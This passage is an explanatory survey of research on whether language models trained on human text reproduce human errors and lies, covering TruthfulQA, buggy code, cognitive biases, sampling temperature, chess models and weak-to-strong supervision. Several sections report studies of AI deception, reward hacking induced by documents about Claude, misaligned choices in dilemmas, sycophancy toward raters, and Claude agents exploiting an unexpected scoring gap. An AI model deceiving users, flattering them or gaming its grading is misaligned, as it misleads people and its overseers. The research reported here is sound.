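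These results fit the compression argument, but the argument failed Krestnikov's more direct test. A false rule with 64 constants takes more space to describe than a rule with one, so training should favour the truth more strongly over the longer rule. Instead, the correct solution's share was 56% with one constant and 51% with 64. The predictability of the wrong answer mattered more than the rule's length. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 55% when the program picked the wrong answer at random and 43% when a visible digit in the problem largely determined it. Krestnikov cautions that the lower figure could reflect less confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false system.

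In real text, a false claim often conflicts with other things people write, which may give truth an advantage. The experiment also removes any such advantage, because its consistent false rules conflicted with little except the correct solutions. Krestnikov found no preference for the truth in Wikipedia paragraphs where every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo" either, but these substitutions were also consistent with each other.

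### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely under a model's training text. They wrote 817 questions to elicit such answers, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They selected 437 of these by testing candidate questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarding ones it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without testing them.

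The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. One person with internet access scored 94%. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. The smallest GPT-3's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was a description of a mirror, while the largest's was that you get seven years of bad luck.

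Lin and colleagues suggested that the larger models had learned human text better, including its misconceptions. The models might instead have failed because of how the questions were worded. To check, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models then did better than the smaller ones. The GPT-Neo/J results also help to answer the objection that the questions were selected to defeat GPT-3, because those models were not used to select them.

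The scoring rules probably explain some of the trend. "No comment" counts as truthful, and so does a true but irrelevant remark like the one about what a mirror is. Larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong. They also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't evade the question, but no model did significantly better than random guessing on it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that many of the questions contain a false assumption, so a model can raise its score by learning to answer "no".

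Joshi and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up which found that truthfulness fell as models grew, then rose again beyond a certain size. This rise is compatible with better prediction of human text. The standard prompt began with trivia questions, and people who write answers to lists of such questions usually know the answers. A better predictor could use this context to give a misconception less probability than it has in human text overall.

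*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) reports that other prompts also changed GPT-3's truthfulness, which rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Andreas interprets this as the model inferring the goals of the supposed author. But Lin and colleagues found that the choice of prompt did not significantly change the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, so much of the improvement came from noncommittal answers.

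Joshi and colleagues proposed that models group writers into personas. Truthful sources may share a formal style, for example, so a model can treat them as similar even when they write about different subjects. The researchers finetuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before finetuning and 74% afterwards. Finetuning on false answers instead reduced the figure to 10%.

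Knowing the answer to one of these questions barely helps in answering another, so the model had apparently learned something more general, perhaps something as superficial as a habit of answering "no". On a different collection of misconceptions, finetuning on true answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, while finetuning on false answers lowered it to 31%.

### Bugs that lead to more bugs

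A good predictor that continues a careless programmer's file should predict more careless code. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on public code, reported that the model wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap in performance between buggy and clean prompts grew with model size. Lin and colleagues cite Codex's bugs as another case in which imitating the training text conflicts with what users want.

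Later tests focused on code where programmers had already made mistakes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, seven models produced roughly as many buggy completions as correct ones on such code. GPT-4's accuracy was 12%, compared with 30% on ordinary code. Of the bugs, 44% were identical to the programmers' own. This is better evidence of imitation than the drop in accuracy, which could occur simply because code that confuses people is difficult.

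The code models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested tended to write the buggy version of code rather than the fixed one, even though their training data contained more of the fixes than of the bugs. The tendency was stronger when only the buggy version had appeared in training. The test may exaggerate it, since its collection of bugs underrepresents those that programmers fixed quickly.

These studies examined where past mistakes occurred and what the training data contained, but did not repeat the Codex comparison between clean and buggy prompts. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes the reverse effect, in which correct, relevant examples in a prompt can substantially reduce bugs. A predictor that infers a programmer's skill from earlier code would behave this way, but good examples also help by showing how to do the task.

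### Human biases in base models and assistants

Psychologists have documented many biases in human judgement. In the framing effect, for example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reviews tests of such biases in language models. GPT-3 made several human-like errors on classic psychology problems, but some intuitive biases seen in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Another study found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can introduce biases that the base model lacked.

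The review also describes a comparison of many models on eight biases, in which 18–57% of responses were consistent with a bias. Two models trained to reason before answering, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than the other models but had no comparable advantage on the remaining biases.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) investigated which stage of training causes models' biases. It finetuned models on different sets of instructions and compared their patterns of bias. Models with the same pretraining had the most similar patterns, and the choice of instructions had only a limited effect.

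*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict the responses in Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In almost every comparison, the base model gave those responses a higher probability than its post-trained version did. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models.

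The gap has been growing. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved with each generation. Less varied answers alone don't explain the gap, because the models' single most likely answer also matched people's answers less often after post-training. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture human shortcuts and biases in reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

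This is compatible with the finding that biases come mainly from pretraining, because a small average shift can leave most of a base model's pattern in place. The Psych-201 scores also cover both biased and unbiased responses, so they don't measure how many biases assistants have lost. Later training can make a model more human-like if designed to do so. Centaur, the model finetuned on people's choices, predicted responses in unfamiliar experiments better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations.

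### What it takes to predict a lie

A lie is predictable to the extent that the context reveals what the liar knows and wants. Suppose a novel has established that a character was at the scene of a crime, and a detective asks about it. Suppose also that half of such characters have something to hide and deny being there 90% of the time, while the other half deny it 5% of the time. If the earlier chapters don't reveal whether the character has something to hide, the probability of a denial is 47.5% and the entropy of the answer is 1.00 bits. If they do, the average entropy falls to 0.38 bits.

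The predictor must also be able to work out what is true. Someone who answers every yes-or-no question falsely is as predictable as someone who always answers truthfully, but only if the predictor can determine the right answers.

Joshi and colleagues looked for both true and false answers inside a small transformer. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and trained the model on equations labelled with an agent's name. Some agents usually used the true meanings and others the false ones. They then trained simple classifiers to read answers from the model's activations for an operator that the agent never used in the training data. For the least truthful agent, the classifiers recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time. For answers to an unrelated operation, the results were 48% and 25%.

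The model therefore seems to have computed both answers and then given the one that fit the agent. It reliably extended an agent's honesty or dishonesty to the new operator only if the training data contained a group of agents who were truthful across operators. Real text is messier because it seldom labels its authors as reliable or unreliable, and the true and false answers may not be equally easy to compute.

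Andreas showed that a model can infer the type of author without labels. In a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. A small neural network learned to predict the articles. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's activations 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for one type of author, 89% of the articles it generated matched that type's beliefs.

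Larger models can also represent the aims behind a deception. In one of Andreas's examples, partly written by a GPT-3 model, Syd eats Lou's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. The plan makes sense only given what Syd knows and what Lou would otherwise find out.

### From predicting liars to deceiving people

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a capable predictor has to model much more than a text's author, because what people write depends on the world around them. To predict a fraudster's next email well, a system would have to represent the truth, the victim's beliefs and the statements that would keep the victim from discovering the truth. These are also the main abilities it would need to deceive someone itself. The concern is that getting better at prediction makes a model more able to deceive,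 even if nobody trains it to.

A common reply is that a predictor can represent a liar without being disposed to lie, just as Yudkowsky's actor could reproduce somebody's mistakes without being error-prone. Andreas's network could write as either kind of consistent author, but its articles contradicted each other, so it had no single set of beliefs of its own.

The reply is correct about the model, but a predicted lie can still mislead its reader. Software that samples from a predictor continuing a fraudster's email will produce a fraudulent email. Whether a system deceives people therefore depends largely on whose writing it continues.

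Prompts give only partial control over whether a model reproduces human errors and lies. Hubinger and colleagues note that a prompt supplies observations, not facts about the world. A sentence stating that the author is honest shows only that somebody wrote it, and liars write such sentences too. They worry most about prompts that lead a model to predict another AI system's output, since that system might be deceptive. They propose asking instead for predictions of what people would write.

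### Does text about misbehaving AI change conduct?

An assistant writes mainly as the character its developers have trained it to be, but pretraining may influence that character. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) by training models on AI-written documents about Claude. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the user intended. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking and another described Claude as never doing it, but neither contained demonstrations. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%.

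Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with the tests used for grading, but some milder effects remained. Hu and colleagues used far more text on the subject than ordinary training data would contain, so the experiment shows that such an effect is possible but doesn't measure its normal size.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. The extra documents about AI made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave the models thousands of dilemmas with two options, such as whether an AI should make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each base model chose the misaligned option, the one that went against its developers' intentions.

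| Text about AI in pretraining | Dilemmas covered by the extra documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect than stories of bad behaviour. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples did somewhat better than the ordinary one, so the harm from those documents didn't persist. Tice and colleagues note that choosing between two written options is a simple test that measures inclinations rather than what a model would do in a realistic task.

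OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a March 2026 follow-up on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained copies on 230,000 of either the good or the bad documents, then trained them to reason. On the original dilemmas, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. On most conversation tests, the good and bad documents led to similar scores, at least as good as those of a copy that had seen neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three copies had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making the subject more prominent to the model.

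The effect of documents also depends on the examples that follow them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical finetuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had trained on first. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar but fragile effect. They trained models on documents about dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximised profit, then trained the models to assign trading ships.

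When the finetuning examples were consistent with both following the charter and seeking profit, a model that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of later cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a model's stated values can be a poor guide to how it acts.

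*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from misbehaving in unrelated ways if it later learned to reward hack, but they didn't.

These experiments varied text about AI systems, not text about dishonest people. The nearest evidence on human falsehoods comes from Joshi and colleagues, who found that finetuning Alpaca on about 650 false answers was enough to make it much less truthful. Those answers demonstrated falsehood rather than describing people who lie, and demonstrations seem to have more effect than descriptions. When Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that demonstrated two of the charter's rules with descriptions of the same length, the models followed those rules less often.

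## How models trained on flawed text can make fewer mistakes than its authors

The argument that a good predictor must reproduce human mistakes assumes that software samples faithfully from predictions of ordinary human text. Few systems in everyday use do this. Developers change how the software picks words, write prompts that suggest a careful author, and train models for goals other than matching human text.

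### Favouring likely words

The table below applies some common settings to the "I'll see you" example. One is a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. Another is truncation, which drops the least likely words before sampling. Top-p sampling, a common form of truncation, keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their combined probability reaches a chosen level, here 95%.

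| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p at 95% | Likeliest word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 50% | 67.1% | 51.0% | 100% |
| soon | 30% | 24.1% | 30.6% | 0% |
| later | 18% | 8.7% | 18.4% | 0% |
| tommorow | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Truncation removes the misspelling here and leaves the other words almost as varied as before. The lower temperature nearly removes it too, but it also halves the probability of "later", which is a good word.

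Lowering the temperature removes fewer errors when there are more acceptable words to choose from. Suppose each word of a 1,000-word passage has a 1% chance of being an error, independently of the others. If there is only one correct word at each point, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the error rate to 0.01% and raises the chance of an error-free passage from 0.004% to 90%. If there are 33 equally likely correct words at each point, each has a probability of 3%, so the same temperature cuts the error rate only to 0.34%, and the chance of an error-free passage is about 3%.

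A model that always picks the likeliest next word will repeat popular misconceptions, because the likeliest continuation is the false one. It can also repeat an error that only a minority of writers make. Suppose 60% of writers explain something correctly, split equally among three wordings that start with different words, while the other 40% all give the same false explanation. The model will start the false explanation, because that explanation's first word has a probability of 40%, while the first word of each correct wording has a probability of 20%.

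Lowering the temperature does not help a model supply facts it lacks. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it will be wrong just as often, although it may give the same wrong date every time.

### Chess models that beat their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model that imitates chess players can outplay all of them. They first proved that it can't by plain sampling if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. The ideal predictor's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their expected scores, which can't exceed the highest.

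Sampling at a lower temperature can let a model make fewer mistakes than the people it learned from. Suppose one chess player always finds the best move in openings and moves at random in endgames, and another does the opposite. If every position has 30 legal moves and the two phases are equally common, each player finds the best move 51.7% of the time. A model that samples from the average of their probabilities does the same. But in every position that average is 51.7% for the best move and 1.7% for each of the others, so a model that always picks the most likely move, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, plays perfectly.

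To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. They limited the games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels of difficulty.

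At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks the most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 are like players rated 1500 who make scattered extra mistakes, while players rated 1500 have more weaknesses in common. Consistent with this, in positions common enough to compare, moves were less varied in the collections that included stronger players. But the models may also have reached the limit of their own ability, since they were small and the two that outperformed their players stopped at about the same rating.

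Most of the improvement came from a minority of positions. In games by the model trained on the weakest players, the near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time, compared with 23% at temperature 1, so removing scattered blunders still left it far from perfect play. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites a transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of human moves and reached a Lichess rating of 2,895. The ratings come from different tests, but better training signals allowed a much larger improvement than a lower temperature did.

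The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* makes the same argument about text in general. It cites a 1906 competition to guess an ox's weight, in which the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. One reader objected that this shows only that a model could surpass the writers it learned from where their errors are mostly noise, and that most human error might be bias. The chess result doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't show how much of the error in ordinary writing is noise.

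### Authors who know different things

Some people write about a subject more often than others. Suppose 70% of people hold a misconception and 30% know the truth, but those who know the truth write about the subject three times as often. The true version then makes up 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of what people write about it, so a model that always picks the most likely version gives the true one.

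Even plain sampling can beat every individual author if authors write mostly about what they know. Suppose a doctor is always right about medicine and always wrong about law, and a lawyer is the reverse. Each would get half the answers right on an even mix of medical and legal questions. If the doctor writes 90% of the medical text and the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text, a model that samples faithfully from that text is right 90% of the time on both subjects. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that both authors are equally likely to have written on either subject.

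Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025) tested both effects by finetuning GPT-2 on facts about invented people and places. In one experiment, each of 100 simulated authors had the right answer for only 20% of the facts and a random wrong answer for the rest. The model's accuracy was over 80% when it picked the most likely answer, but close to 20% when it sampled at temperature 1. In another experiment, authors wrote more often about facts they knew. With enough authors, the model was almost always right, even though each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues present this as a way around shared misconceptions, but they describe the simulated authors' false beliefs as random substitutions, so the experiment doesn't directly test a misconception that most authors share.

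Combining facts was harder when no single author knew all of them. For example, one author might know who founded a company and another might know where that person was born, and the model is asked where the company's founder was born. A model with a billion parameters learned the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Rephrasing the training text raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because each step then needed only a fact that some author had stated.

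### Asking for an expert

A prompt can change which authors a model imitates. Suppose one in ten writers on a subject is an expert who makes an error in 2% of statements, while the others make one in 20%. The overall error rate is 18.2%. A context that makes an expert author 90% likely reduces the predicted rate to 3.8%, and one that leaves no doubt reduces it to 2%, the lowest rate such a context can reach. Sampling at a low temperature might reduce it further if the experts make different mistakes.

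This works only if the model has the relevant knowledge when it isn't imitating an expert. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb* using Maia-2, the chess network that predicts human moves from the position and the players' ratings. They chose positions where the network predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activations. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the players' ratings.

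Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of move. With the rating set below 1200, the network had picked the best move in 14.4% of these positions. After retraining, it did so in 82.8% of new positions of the same kind. Retraining the layer only on internal states for the highest ratings produced most of this improvement. So the information needed to pick the best move was still largely available when the network predicted blunders.

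These positions favour that conclusion because the researchers selected ones where the network already finds the best move at high ratings. They also trained a separate last layer for each concept, and these layers worked much less well on positions involving other concepts. Still, a system that predicts a beginner's mistake can have the knowledge to avoid it.

Conditioning becomes less reliable when the prompt describes more skill than any author had. Maia-2's top category covers players rated 2000 and above, so it has no setting for a player rated 4000. A user can prompt a language model with a description of an infallible author, but no human text shows what such an author would write. In real writing, a description like that may be a better sign of fiction or boasting than of accuracy.

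Readers of the forum post discussed a similar case, in which a model trained on scientific papers up to 2010 has to continue the title of a paper dated 2020. Predicting the real paper would require anticipating ten years of discoveries. One reader thought a sufficiently intelligent system could work some of them out from the earlier evidence, as Darwin inferred from an orchid's shape that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. Another pointed out that nothing in the older papers would describe a species of bacteria discovered later. The model might instead write a paper that somebody could have invented in 2010. Pretraining wouldn't have corrected this, because the training text contained no 2020 papers to compare with the model's predictions.

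### Learning from an unreliable teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, tested whether a strong model can learn a task from a weaker model's answers without copying all its mistakes. Small models stood in for human supervisors who might one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. The researchers finetuned a weak model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and finetuned a stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

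They reported the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would score 90% if trained on correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors but over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

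The students did copy some errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must have copied at least 10 errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. But when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely.

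Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

This doesn't contradict the argument about perfect prediction. As Burns and colleagues point out, a student trained on unlimited labels would imitate the supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap. Their students did better because they had limited training on the labels and could draw on their pretraining. Human errors may also be easier to copy than a small model's, because the student has already learned to predict human errors from pretraining on human text.

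Later work has tried to explain which errors a student copies. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations that rely on some advantage of the student, such as greater capacity or training that ends before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) emphasises complementary knowledge, meaning that the student and teacher get different questions right. On this view, a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time.

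*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically that a simple class of student models inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, so the supervisors' accuracy alone doesn't determine how much the student will improve. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the improvement can fail when the supervisor and the training data share a bias caused by an imbalance between groups. Shared errors are also a problem when software picks the likeliest word.

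Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 test with two small Qwen models in which two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production. Anthropic also found that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in ways it had not expected, so a high recovery score on one dataset doesn't show that a method filters out errors in general.

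### Entropy before and after post-training

A low temperature can also counteract the drift that occurs when a model continues its own text. GPT-2's predictions became steadily more uncertain as it generated more text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether larger models have the same problem by comparing the entropy of each model's predictions during generation with its loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated in this sense.

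Researchers tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as each passage went on, but the entropy of the text they generated kept rising. For articles and stories, this upward drift was almost as strong in large models as in small ones. At the rate of improvement typical of the newer families, reducing it tenfold would take a model roughly 50 million times as large. For code, the drift shrank faster with model size.

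Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are responsible. A model has to give some probability to words it saw only once in training, but when sampling produces one, the model has little experience of how to continue. In their simplified account, the chance of producing such a word is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1),

where m is the number of training tokens and α measures how quickly words become rarer as one goes down a list ordered by frequency. For the code they tested, α was about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data would make such words ten times less likely. For ordinary text α is close to 1, and more data hardly helps. The account matches the results fairly well, but Cao and colleagues had only three datasets to compare.

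Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy of the model's predictions but makes it a worse predictor. In the "I'll see you" example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the entropy from 1.58 to 1.20 bits and raises the loss on human messages from 1.58 to 1.74 bits. Top-p sampling at 95% rules out "tommorow" altogether, so the loss would be infinite.

Instruction tuning had the same two effects in Cao and colleagues' tests. The largest tuned models ended with too little entropy, although this pattern didn't hold in every family. A model with low entropy can still be inaccurate, since it can assign high probability to a false answer. Cao and colleagues also proved that a model's entropy can in principle be corrected without increasing its loss, by adjusting each word's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. Their procedure is too slow to use, but it shows that stable text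 doesn't necessarily require a worse predictor.

### What rewards remove and what they add

An assistant stops predicting human text because its later training has a different goal. If 30% of writers answer a question correctly, a base model minimizes its loss by giving the correct answer a probability of 30%. When reinforcement learning awards one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, the average reward is highest if that probability is 100%. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove even a misconception that most writers share, whereas sampling at a low temperature would make it appear more often.

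This requires the model to produce the right answer at least occasionally and the grader to recognise it. Some answers are easy to check without knowing them in advance. For example, a program can test whether a piece of text produces a given hash. A reader of the forum post argued that a model could go from solving such a problem 1% of the time to solving it every time.

When the graders are people, or models trained on people's preferences, the reward also reflects the graders' mistakes. Suppose a user states a false belief that 60% of raters share. Those raters approve only of answers that agree with the user, and the other 40% approve only of corrections. If each approval earns one point, always agreeing earns 0.6 points on average and always correcting earns 0.4, so training favours agreement. If 30% of people's replies to that claim had agreed with it, an assistant that always agrees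 would make the error more than three times as often as people do.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes a related point about flattery, which might raise a human rater's score without improving the answer. The commenter argues that a capable model could learn to distinguish what raters reward from what is really a good answer, and should aim for the good answer. The commenter offers no measurements, but the argument fits the finding that students recovered the least when they learned to predict human preferences.

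Further training can also reduce such errors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers. But people had already identified these failures and could measure them, and an error that graders share is hard to measure in this way.

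### What is lost with human variation

Someone who wants a fact or a correctly spelled letter loses nothing when an assistant stops imitating human slips, but the changes that remove slips also remove other variation. One reader of the forum post objected to calling the difference between the most likely word and the word an author chose "noise", because it could be creativity. Variation can also help improve accuracy. A common method is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer, which doesn't help if every answer is the same.

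The loss is most serious when a model is meant to imitate people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions from an American survey about the economy. In one task, each model answered repeatedly as a survey participant. In the other, it estimated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table shows the average error as the percentage of answers that would have to change to match the real survey.

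| Model | Answering as participants: base | Answering as participants: post-trained | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Post-training made the models much worse at answering like a varied group of people, but two of the three became better at describing that group. So a post-trained model can estimate fairly well how opinions vary without showing that variation in its own answers. Even at a temperature of 1.5, a post-trained model's answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base model's. Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, about twofold, while base models understated them by about 30%.

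The base models were still poor substitutes for real participants. Assuming every option was equally popular would have given an error of 27.1%, about the same as theirs. The models did better on a measure that gives credit for choosing an option close to the right one.

Simulated pupils need to make mistakes. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) explains that trainee teachers benefit from practising with learners whose weaknesses are known and stable. Such pupils are difficult to simulate because developers train models to be broadly capable and then ask them to show partial knowledge, which *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls a "competence paradox". Teachers also find simulated pupils too attentive and articulate, according to research that *StudentSim* (2026) reviews.

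In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils who had departed from their assigned level of knowledge. In a lesson on subtraction with borrowing, the pupil used knowledge or methods it wasn't supposed to have in 67% of these lapses. The researchers selected only conversations with lapses, so the figures don't show how often lapses occur overall.

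They then recreated some of the situations with five model configurations. When GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original subtraction pupils, received only the teacher's last question, it lapsed again 62% of the time. With the earlier conversation included, it lapsed 70–90% of the time, depending on how they presented the conversation. More capable models generally kept to the role better, so greater ability doesn't prevent a model from playing a pupil convincingly, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in conversations when it reasoned at length.

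Predicting a student's exact mistake is also harder for models than solving the problem. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) reports that one model solved 92% of a set of mathematics problems but correctly simulated students' answers only 66% of the time. For another model, the figures were 74% and 41%.

Part of the problem may be that a prompt to act as a weak student requires a model to suppress what it knows, as *HACHIMI-II* (2026) points out. Its alternative keeps a running estimate of what the learner knows and uses fixed rules to turn that estimate into limits on the simulated pupil's behaviour. On three sets of real test answers, the spread of scores among its simulated pupils was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real spread than that of the best competing method. Maia-2's developers avoided the problem by training it directly on the moves of chess players at each level, including their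 blunders.
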